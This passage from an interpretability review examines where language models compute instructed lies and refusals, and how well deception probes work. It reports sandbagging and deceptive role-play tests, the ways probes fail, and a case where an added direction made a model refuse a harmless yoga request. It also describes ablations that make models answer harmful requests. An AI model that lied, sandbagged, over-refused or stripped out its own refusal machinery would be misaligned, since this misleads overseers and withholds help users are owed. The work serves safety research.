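The same paper traces how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Automatic tracing found 257 important neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer, even though its label was sensible.

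One neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions, so a single readable neuron can sometimes control a step of reasoning. But the "say Austin" group includes a neuron whose description is about words ending in "un", which someone searching the descriptions for Austin would have missed. Picking 23 neurons out of 257 also leaves most of the circuit unexplained, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits are too large for a person to interpret easily.

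### Facts spread over readable neurons

Not every piece of knowledge has its own neuron, even if neurons are readable and some circuits are small. In their work on facts, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which is further evidence that neurons are readable.

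Simple addition can explain why removing a single neuron may not change a model's answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France scores "Paris" 8 points above the next-best answer, and 50 neurons each contribute 0.4 points to that lead. They might represent France, capital cities, the Seine and so on. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 7.6, so the model still answers "Paris". If nothing else changes, the answer flips only when the 21st neuron is removed. An auditor who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none was necessary, and might find none labelled "the capital of France is Paris".

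Refusal could work the same way. A model might decline to explain how to make a bomb because of the combined effect of neurons for explosives, injury, illegality and apologies, each easy to understand, without any single neuron for refusal. Or those neurons could all feed into one that controls the outcome, as the "say a capital" neuron often does. Counting the readable neurons can't distinguish these cases, because a function can be spread across many neurons even when each one is easy to understand.

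Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, but a neuron that adds only one may still be unsafe to remove. Deleting the neuron that adds "John", for example, could damage what the model knows about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron's automated description doesn't mention "John" because it covers only what activates the neuron, not what the neuron adds. Similarly, a neuron that adds "I can't" might help a model both refuse a dangerous request and report that it can't open a file.

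Even if every neuron had one job, the directions that neurons write to could overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination in models that are using most of their capacity, because the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do and because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, good results from reading neurons don't guarantee good results from probing the residual stream.

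## Where deception can be read from a model's activations

Most attempts to detect deception inside a language model use linear probes on the residual stream rather than individual neurons. A working probe may be enough to alert an auditor to deception, but it can be of little help in finding the components that produce the deception.

### How to build a deception probe

Building a probe takes a set of contrasting examples, a choice of layer and token, a fitted direction, and a test in new settings. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, did this for six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They took exam-style multiple-choice questions and had each model argue sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for a wrong one. An evaluator model then checked whether the arguments followed the instructions. The researchers recorded the activation vector $h$ at the final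 token and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an argument is deceptive:

$P(\text{deceptive}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The vector $w$ is the direction that best separates the two groups, and $b$ sets the threshold.

Probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, and declined slightly after that. The best probes, on models with extra training in reasoning, were right more than 90% of the time. Probes on ordinary models with at least 7 billion parameters reached 70–80%, and those on models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. The small models were also worse at the task. The evaluator classified 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest, so there may have been less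 deception for the probes to detect.

The model was instructed to produce all of these lies. Besides being dishonest, its arguments for wrong answers probably contain more false statements and more strained reasoning, and a probe could succeed by detecting either. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. Testing the probe on other kinds of lies is the best protection against these problems.

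### Why one signal can have many directions

Boxo and colleagues also erased the probe's direction from the recorded activations and trained a new probe on what was left. If $u$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, the erased activation is

$h' = h - (u \cdot h)u$

Nothing remains along $u$, so the second probe has to use a different direction. The researchers repeated this until accuracy fell to chance, which took about 20 rounds for Qwen 3B and nearly 100 for Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B.

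Even one neuron can leave a signal that survives the first round, so we can't conclude that these larger models keep deception in a hundred places. Suppose a neuron fires only during deception and adds 2 to each of two coordinates. The rest of the text also makes the coordinates vary, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The best probe relies mostly on the first coordinate because it varies less. Its weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, and it is right about 87% of the time. Erasing the probe's direction, (4, 1), removes only part of the neuron's signal, which lies along (1, 1). A second probe trained on the remainder is still right about 65% of the time. With more coordinates and more unequal noise, the same neuron's signal could survive more rounds.

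A single round can also erase a signal that comes from a thousand neurons, if they all write along one direction and the noise is equal in every direction. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to the number of components.

The result implies that a new probe can still detect deception after one direction is erased. Similarly, a decoder could still identify the task in monkey recordings after researchers removed each cell's average preference. Later layers might also be able to use the remaining signal. Boxo and colleagues altered only the recorded activations, not the running model, so they didn't test whether the model would still deceive.

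### Where the instructed answer is clearest

A model has to compute a false answer before it gives one, and Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, looked for the layers where that answer is easiest to read. They asked models to label factual statements "True" or "False", using prompts that demanded honesty, deception, or neither. Llama 3.1 8B mostly followed the deceptive prompt, and its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell to 10%, from 97% with the neutral prompt. Mistral 7B rarely lied on the same statements, and its accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

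Whichever prompt the model had received, probes predicted the instructed answer best near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Google's Gemma 2 9B, well before the output. But an auditor who can read the answer still doesn't know whether it's a lie, because "True" is a lie only when the statement is false. In the exclusive-or example, such a probe would detect the output, not the instruction to lie.

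Long and colleagues also compared sparse autoencoder features across the prompts. In Llama, the features active under honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between about layers 10 and 16, while those under honest and neutral prompts stayed very similar. These layers are a plausible place to look for the step that reverses the answer. However, words in the deceptive prompt such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly" could account for part of the difference, and the researchers didn't intervene on any of the features.

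### Features the probe uses and features the model uses

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did intervene. They took the same kind of statements, gave Gemma 2 9B the deceptive prompt, and built a probe at layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a random example of one kind gets a higher score than a random example of the other. A value of 0.5 is guessing.)

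They then split the probe into sparse autoencoder features. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the probe's score is roughly

$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i (w \cdot d_i)$

The researchers ranked all 16,384 features twice, first by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe, and then by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. This is far more than the one or so expected by chance, but it means the probe and the model depend on mostly different features.

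Finally, they subtracted groups of features from the running model and counted how often its answer changed:

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by both alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features the model was most sensitive to | 5.4% |
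| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted its score more than three times as much as the features high on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. Alignment is misleading because a feature's contribution is its alignment multiplied by its activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5, more than a feature with an alignment of 0.9 that never fires, which contributes nothing. An auditor who chose "deception features" from the probe's weights alone would mostly get features with little influence on the answer.

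I find the first row of the table even more informative. The direction found by the probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly, but removing it entirely left about 82% of the answers unchanged. Most of the answers therefore didn't depend on it, perhaps because the model used other directions or because later layers compensated.

In a sample of 800 statements, Gemma initially answered "True" 710 times, so it often failed to follow the instruction to lie. Removing the features high on both lists changed 86 of those answers to "False", and 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True". The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so it lied slightly more often. These features influence whether the model answers "True" or "False", but the experiment does not show that they are specific to deception. Tiwari and colleagues caution that they mainly studied one layer of one model.

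### Probes on unfamiliar lies

An auditor would usually have to train a probe on lies that are easy to produce and use it on lies that aren't. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this with a model from Mistral. They trained probes on direct fabrications, then tried them on four kinds of lies from an existing benchmark. For comparison, they trained another probe on each kind of lie and tested it on new examples of the same kind. The table gives the AUROC two-thirds of the way through the network:

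| Lie in the test | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, as instructed | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

(The probes in the last column used activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable.)

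In every case, the activations contained information that distinguished lies from honest replies, but a probe trained on other lies often failed to find it. In the last row, the probe gave the honest reply a higher deception score 87% of the time. Moustafa and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial of dangerous knowledge. A more modest possibility is that the probe had learned to detect confident invention, which a denial of knowledge doesn't resemble. Reversing the probe's scores would fix this case, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance to do this.

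More complicated probes didn't reliably help, and neither did sparse autoencoder features in a separate comparison on Gemma 2 27B. The researchers also varied the lies used for training, and a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best option for any of the four tests. Repeatedly erasing the probe's direction only partly removed the signal, and the researchers suggested that the representation of deception is partly distributed. As the two-coordinate example shows, it could be distributed across directions without being distributed across components.

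These results are much worse than some earlier ones. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published probes for strategic deception. One used a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. According to Moustafa and colleagues, the Apollo team reported near-perfect performance in distinguishing deceptive responses from controls. The same design averaged an AUROC of 0.41 in the newer tests.

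In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) reused some of Apollo's data to find out why transfer fails. They trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B playing deceptive characters. It transferred fairly well to one of two insider-trading tests (0.87), less well to the other (0.71), and poorly to sandbagging (0.61), in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

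They then broke the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. For each new test, they searched the first 100 components for a small set on which a role-play probe would transfer well. With only 8 to 15 components, the probe nearly matched one trained on the new test itself. For sandbagging, this raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.83. So role-play activations contain useful directions, but an ordinary probe puts its weight on the wrong ones.

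The search needed labeled examples of the new lies, which an auditor may not have. When a language model instead chose components from written descriptions, without those labels, the score rose to 0.88 on the harder insider trading test but only to 0.66 on sandbagging.

The useful components also differed from test to test. Running the search on each full dataset produced sets of 13, 7 and 14 components, with five components appearing in more than one set. Random sets of those sizes, drawn from 100 components, would share three or four on average. The overlap is therefore very weak evidence for a common set of deception directions, even though each test had a small set that worked.

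### Whether the examples are really deception

Poor transfer could mean that different lies have different mechanisms, or that some examples labeled as lies aren't lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something.

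Role-play makes it hard to tell whether a probe has detected deception by the model itself. In the insider trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, makes a trade on a secret tip, and then answers when its boss asks whether it had inside information. The model might be deceiving someone, or it might be writing dialogue for a deceptive character. In the second case, a probe that transfers from role-play to insider trading may have transferred only from one fiction to another.

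Smith and colleagues found signs that models treat some of these tests as fiction. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president, it described its straight posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. When they asked it who would write prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

The same problem affects the kinds of lies that Moustafa and colleagues used. In an early version of the dangerous-question test, Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Deceiving the user would have required hiding that aim. In a variant of the identity test, Gemini received a prompt stating that it was Qwen, and it rarely dropped the claim under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answers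 were honest mistakes.

Labels based on a model's written reasoning are more reliable when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. But a probe that does well on those examples might detect only deception that the model puts into words. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether probes work on strategic deception, not that the probes will fail.

### Whether deception needs components of its own

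One reason to expect deception to have few components of its own is that honest tasks need the same abilities. To deceive someone, a model has to keep track of what is true, model what the listener believes, and choose words that serve a goal. Answering a factual question also requires knowing what is true, explaining something to a beginner requires modeling what they don't know, and planning a trip requires working toward a goal. If deception only combines these abilities, removing the components it uses would also make the model worse at teaching and planning.

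Angelou and Smith (2025) raise a related problem in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*. "Deception" describes a model in terms of its intentions, and it isn't clear how such descriptions relate to the model's internal algorithms. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no component for them, because its search for good moves produces each one separately.

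This argument is incomplete because even if lies use the same ingredients as honest answers, something has to make the model give the false answer when it could have given the true one. That last step could be localized, and many kinds of lies could share it.

Experiments on instructed lying have found small sets of attention heads that affect whether a model lies. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) studied a model that answered correctly only 2% of the time because it had been instructed to lie. Patching attention activations from honest runs into five neighboring layers raised its accuracy to 63%, and only 46 heads in those layers, or 0.9% of all the heads in the network, had any effect. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B and found that setting 12 of its 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to about the rate at which the model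 makes ordinary mistakes.

Huan and colleagues also traced how the model constructs the lie. Chat models process a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. At those tokens, attention brings in the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. Attention at the final token before the reply then retrieves the result around layer 13. The researchers didn't find the same pattern when the model told the truth.

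Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, ran the reverse test on the same model, replacing the activations of some heads in honest runs with those heads' average activations from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the shift toward lying, while replacing the same number of random heads had almost no effect. So for instructed lies, a small group of heads is close to necessary, and a small group is close to sufficient when the rest of the model is intact.

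These heads may not be specific to deception. They may only deliver the instruction to the place where the model forms its answer. A good test would be to ask the model to write plausible wrong options for a multiple-choice quiz, an honest task that also requires false answers. If removing the 12 heads made the model fail at this task, their function would be to produce wrong answers on request, whether or not the task is deceptive.

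Yang and colleagues found some evidence that the step isn't unique to lying. They compared the direction that separates true from false statements under an honest prompt with the one that separates them under a lying prompt. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to rotate apart around layer 9, and ended up almost opposite. The same rotation appeared when the model had to work out whether an object was on the left or right from another person's point of view, which involves no deception.

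This only modestly supports the argument from shared abilities. Near the output, activations largely reflect the word the model is about to produce, so any task that reverses the answer should also reverse the direction. The two tasks could also use different heads, since the patching experiment covered only lying. Testing the model on left and right after removing the lying heads would help settle whether the tasks share heads.

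It's also unclear how much of this applies to lies a model tells without being instructed to. When Yang and colleagues told the model to lie and it answered truthfully anyway, its activations along the direction that separates honest from lying prompts still resembled those of successful lies. That direction seems to track the instruction, so a probe based on it would raise false alarms and might miss uninstructed lies.

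Some of the signal did carry over. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish instructed lies from honest answers by how activations changed from layer to layer. It was 90% accurate on such examples and 68% accurate when the model was given a role with a reason to lie, such as a salesperson. The 68% is well above chance, so the two kinds of lying may share part of their mechanism, although a salesperson prompt can also lead the model to role-play.

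If lies share a final step in which the model replaces a true answer with a false one, that step would cover only false statements. A model can also deceive by omission, such as by selling a car without mentioning its faulty brakes. Disabling the shared step might do nothing to prevent this, because the model never has to replace a true answer with a false one.

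## Where refusal is computed, by intervention

Refusals are easy to recognize, so researchers can change something inside a model and count how often it refuses. In 2024 this approach suggested that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations. Later experiments complicated that result by finding more directions, then tracing refusal to particular layers, heads and neurons.

### The refusal direction

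In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction.

They then tested whether this direction affects behavior. Without it, the models answered many harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. So the direction is close to necessary for refusal, and it is sufficient in the weak sense that adding it produces refusal when the rest of the model is intact.

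Comparing averages was enough to find this direction, so refusal is easier to locate than the kind of test was in the altered monkey data. But thousands of neurons and attention heads can add to one direction, and the experiment didn't identify which ones do. The harmful instructions were also the ones that the models refused, so the direction could represent the harmfulness of a request, the decision to refuse it, or some of both.

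### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for directions that control refusal in both of the ways Arditi and colleagues had tested, but that barely change a model's answers to harmless requests. They found whole cones of them. A two-dimensional cone contains every mixture

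$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2, \quad \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0$

of two directions $b_1$ and $b_2$ at right angles (leaving out the case where both weights are zero), and every direction in it affects refusal.

A model with a cone of refusal directions may still have only one refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever $x + y > 1.5$, and both $x$ and $y$ are 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. If either drops to 0 on a harmful request, the sum is only 1 and the model doesn't refuse. Adding 2 to either one makes the model refuse a harmless request. By the 2024 tests, $x$ and $y$ are both refusal directions, and they are at right angles, but the model makes only one decision.

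Removing one direction may also weaken another at right angles to it in later layers, because those layers are nonlinear. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leaves the other unchanged across layers. They found several refusal directions that met it, which is good evidence that more than one internal signal contributes to refusal. But independent signals could still feed into a single decision, as $x$ and $y$ do.

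Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each category had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet steering the model along different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much.

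Sparse autoencoder features offered an explanation. The categories shared a core group of refusal features, and each also had its own features that shaped the style of the refusal. The core group is the closest thing to a single refusal mechanism in this work, but it is not a single direction. Earlier work, such as *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), had also looked for features that control refusal.

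### Recognizing harm without refusing

The 2024 experiment couldn't separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2025, and *Minionese* (2026) summarizes their results. They found a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the formatting tokens that follow it. By intervening on these directions, they showed that recognizing harm and refusing can occur separately. Some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing while it still represents the request as harmful.

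An auditor could therefore use a probe for harmfulness to detect a dangerous request even when the model complies with it. However, an intact representation of harm does not assure the auditor that the model will refuse, because it shows only that the first step is working.

### Moving weights between models

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights responsible for refusal by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without safety training. One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, its safety-trained version. The other was two Llama 3.1 8B models. The researchers used only harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so any new refusal had to come from the transplanted weights.

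In both pairs and on all three sets of harmful requests, MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights did. A larger test on the DeepSeek pair used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that the safety-trained model had wrongly refused:

| Transplanted weights | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
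| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

Attention may still matter a lot for refusal. The model that received the weights already had working attention heads, which may have detected harmful requests well enough. A transplant locates only the difference between two models, and the parts they share can be just as necessary.

The table also contains a sign that the parts interact. The researchers chose 100 harmful requests that the complete safety-trained model refused. The separate attention and MLP transplants account for at most 69 of these refusals in total. Apart from some chance variation in the replies, the other 31 or more must have needed both kinds of weights together, or some of the few weights that belong to neither.

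### Why one score per part isn't enough

The interactions became clearer when Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. On the 100 harmful requests, layers 8–11 restored 13 refusals, more than any other block. Layers 16–19 restored no more than 7 on their own. But transplanting both blocks restored 29, so the second block was worth at least 16 refusals when the first was already there. If $f$ is the number of refusals restored, the interaction between blocks A and B is

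$f(A, B) - f(A) - f(B) \ge 29 - 13 - 7 = 9$

which is more than the second block achieved alone.

Adding blocks sometimes lowered refusal. When the researchers added blocks one at a time, always choosing the most helpful one left, refusals reached 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 with the seventh (layers 0–3), a drop small enough to be chance. But in a smaller test, adding the same block last cut refusals from 24 to 19 out of 30, even though it had restored 2 refusals by itself. Refusals dropped at least once in five of the six sequences they tried.

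A map that gives each part of a model one score is accurate only if the part has the same effect whatever else is in the model. Layers 0–3 helped slightly when transplanted alone and hurt when transplanted with the other six blocks, so no single score can describe them. Seven blocks can form 127 combinations, and testing them singly covers only seven. An auditor who ranks thousands of neurons one by one tests a far smaller share. The ranking can still suggest where to look, but the auditor then has to test the chosen neurons together.

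The evidence for a particular depth also has weaknesses. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, but usually by a small margin. In the Llama pair they restored 2, 0 and 1 of 30 refusals on the three sets of requests, and on the second set every other block also scored 0. Larger transplants gave mixed results. In the DeepSeek pair the second half of the network restored more refusals than the first half, which contains layers 8–11. In the Llama pair the first half did better on two sets of requests and tied on the third.

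### From detecting harm to producing a refusal

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry out each of the two steps of refusal Zhao and colleagues had separated. They compared 18 chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with the same models before chat training.

For the first step, they trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests using the output of each attention or MLP block. For the second, they measured how far each block pushes the model toward refusing. They converted the residual stream $h$ into a score $z_w(h)$ for every possible next word $w$, and compared a set $R$ of refusal words with a set $C$ of compliance words:

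$E(h) = \log \sum_{w \in R} e^{z_w(h)} - \log \sum_{w \in C} e^{z_w(h)}$

A block's contribution is the change in $E$ when its output is added to the residual stream. The researchers scored each block by subtracting its average contribution on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. A block that raises $E$ by 5 on harmful requests and by 4 on harmless ones scores only 1, because most of its push toward refusal is not specific to harmful requests.

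Harmfulness was easier to read from attention blocks than from MLP blocks in every model, especially in early layers. MLP blocks contributed more to refusal than attention blocks did in all 18 chat models, and in the median model about 64% of their positive contribution came from the last quarter of the layers. This may partly reflect the measure, which is based on the words the model is about to produce, since models tend to determine those words near the output. But before chat training, the same measure attributed only 23% to the last quarter, so it doesn't always give late layers such a large share.

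The researchers also tested whether the two steps are connected. They ran Gemma 4 12B on harmless requests but replaced the outputs of selected attention blocks with those from matching harmful requests. The model then refused 58 of 100 harmless requests, up from 14. When the researchers also restored the original outputs of a few later MLP blocks, refusals fell back to 16. The signal from attention had evidently reached the reply through those MLP blocks.

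This pathway wasn't equally clear in every model. In Qwen3.5 9B, the attention swap left the number of refusals at 29. In Gemma, resetting the selected later MLP blocks removed 82.3% of the shift toward refusal, but resetting a random set of later blocks removed almost as much, 73.5%. In Qwen3 8B, the selected blocks accounted for 65% and the random set for 30%. So the effect was fairly specific to the selected blocks in Qwen3, while in Gemma many later blocks could interrupt the signal.

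### Detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for individual attention heads and neurons in six models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model. Heads that attended much more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement counted as detection heads. They then found the direction that separates refusals from helpful answers while the model writes its reply. The heads that push most strongly along this direction counted as refusal heads, and the neurons that do so counted as safety neurons.

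The detection heads were mainly in early and middle layers, and the refusal heads came later. Removing detection heads or safety neurons weakened the refusal heads' output far more than removing random ones. In five of the models, inserting the detection heads' outputs from a harmful prompt into a harmless run closed 39–71% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution. The reverse swap closed only 20–35%, so harmful requests probably also reach the refusal heads by other routes, which still work when the detection heads' signal is missing. In Llama 3, the figures were 18% and less than 1%, so the detection heads seem to be a minor route in that model.

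These heads may detect only individual harmful words, because every harmful prompt used to find them contained a word that made it harmful. A request can also be harmful only because of how ordinary words combine, such as a request to publish a patient's medical records rather than protect them. Heads that respond to "bomb" may not help the model recognize such requests.

Earlier work had suggested that refusal could depend on even less. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disrupted one attention head in Llama 2 7B for each harmful request, choosing the head that mattered most to that request. The share of requests the model answered rose from 4% to 64%. Disrupting a single head chosen for a whole set of requests also had a large effect. But the damage was large only when they disrupted what a head attended to, and shrinking its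 output did much less. If refusal simply needed the head's signal, losing that signal should have been enough to cause the damage, so some of it may have come from misleading information that the disrupted head passed on, as with the microprocessor transistors that were stuck on.

### Heads that work against refusal

A model can also fail to refuse because some of its components suppress refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout the thinking that reasoning models write out before they answer. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

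The researchers traced the drop in the score to a small group of attention heads scattered across the deeper layers. Switching off the strongest of these heads reduced the rate of harmful replies to below 10%. An auditor who checked only the parts that promote refusal could find all of them working in a model that still complies with dangerous requests.

However, the high score during reasoning may have reflected harm in the request rather than an intention to refuse. The probe's examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harm. That would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that harmfulness remained readable while six Qwen reasoning models were thinking, but the push toward refusal stayed weak until the start of the answer.

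One of the models with this drop is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, into which Zong and colleagues transplanted MLP weights. Either transplanting MLP weights or removing attention heads can apparently restore refusals in a model like this, so a change that restores refusal doesn't necessarily show where it was lost. Yin and colleagues caution that superposition and compensation by other parts of the model limit what their ablations can establish.

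### Where the maps agree and clash

| Experiment | Parts that affect refusal | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | MLP weights | Layers 8–11 of 28 or 32, usually by a small margin |
| Weng and colleagues | Attention blocks carry harmfulness, and MLP blocks push toward refusal | Early layers for harmfulness, late layers for refusal |
| Chu and colleagues | Some heads detect harm, and neurons and other heads push toward refusal | Early and middle layers for detection, later layers for refusal |
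| Yin and colleagues | Some attention heads suppress refusal | Deeper layers |

Both experiments that tested for the two steps found that attention carries information about harm before later parts of the model produce the refusal. Three of the four experiments found an important role for MLP blocks or neurons, and the fourth, by Yin and colleagues, examined only attention heads. I would expect less agreement if the results were only artifacts of each method.

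The results place refusal at different depths. Layers 8–11 are about a third of the way through the network, while Weng and colleagues found most of the push toward refusal in the last quarter. Both results could be correct, because new weights in layers 8–11 can change what the later layers receive, and those layers may then produce the refusal words. Where an auditor locates refusal would therefore depend on whether the test measured the cause of a changed reply or the point where refusal words become likely.

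The role of late attention heads is also unclear. Chu and colleagues found late heads that promote refusal, Yin and colleagues found deep heads that suppress it, and Weng and colleagues found that attention contributed little overall. Cancellation could explain the difference, because Weng and colleagues measured whole attention blocks, in which heads that push in opposite directions offset each other. Across the layers of their chat models, the attention blocks' negative contributions were typically about 1.2 times as large as the positive ones. Measuring whole blocks could therefore miss heads that strongly affect refusal.

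### Whether refusal parts do anything else

The best evidence that some neurons are specific to safety comes from a model that handles images as well as text. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, selected neurons in Qwen3-VL 8B that were important on harmful requests. They then switched these neurons off, and separately switched off random neurons from the same layers:

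| Neurons switched off | Unsafe replies, harmful images | Unsafe replies, harmful text | Multilingual math score | Image question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| Random | 26.1% | 20.7% | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Safety | 51.2% | 58.4% | 69.2 | 66.1 |

Removing the safety neurons made the model much less safe but barely lowered its scores on the two general tests. This is a real dissociation, and the random neurons are a good control. But the researchers had already excluded any neuron that was also important on harmless inputs, so they selected for specificity before testing it. The result shows that some neurons matter for safety and not for these general tests, but it leaves open what share of the neurons behind refusal are like this. Without the safety neurons, the model still replied safely to more than 40% of the harmful requests, and the excluded neurons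 may have been responsible for some of those replies.

In a separate experiment, Shi, Shen and colleagues gave the model more safety training but let only the safety neurons change. Unsafe replies fell to 6.2% for harmful images and 5.5% for harmful text. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered them to 7.7% and 7.3%. As with edits to facts, being able to change a behavior by training certain neurons is weak evidence that the behavior was located in those neurons before.

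Chu and colleagues tested specificity by measuring how strongly their refusal heads push toward refusal on different kinds of input:

| Input | Llama 2 | Guanaco | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.235 | 0.425 | 0.976 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.356 |
| Math problems | 0.117 | 0.084 | −0.054 |
| Simple neutral prompts | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.259 |

The heads respond to more than difficulty, since they wrote less along the refusal direction on math problems than on neutral prompts. In Qwen3 they wrote almost four times as much along it on harmful requests as on neutral ones, while in Llama 2 the ratio was only 1.6. The test measures only this direction, so a head could write nothing along it during a math problem and still write something essential to the solution along another.

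When the team strengthened these parts in all six models, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by about 3 to 4 points in five of them. Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful also rose from 32% to 48%. These effects could mean that the parts serve other functions, but strengthening a part pushes it beyond its normal activity, which might do damage whatever its function. The refusals of harmless requests that came with Zong and colleagues' MLP weights are better evidence of overlap, because those weights were at their normal strength. In the DeepSeek pair, at least, the weights that produce justified refusals aren't cleanly separate from those that produce mistaken ones.

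Removing a refusal direction also has side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues measured them on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Removing a direction found with the 2024 method lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing their optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, removing the optimized directions lowered scores about 40% less on average, so some of the apparent overlap between refusal and truthfulness came from using an imprecise direction. But every model's score still fell with either kind of direction.

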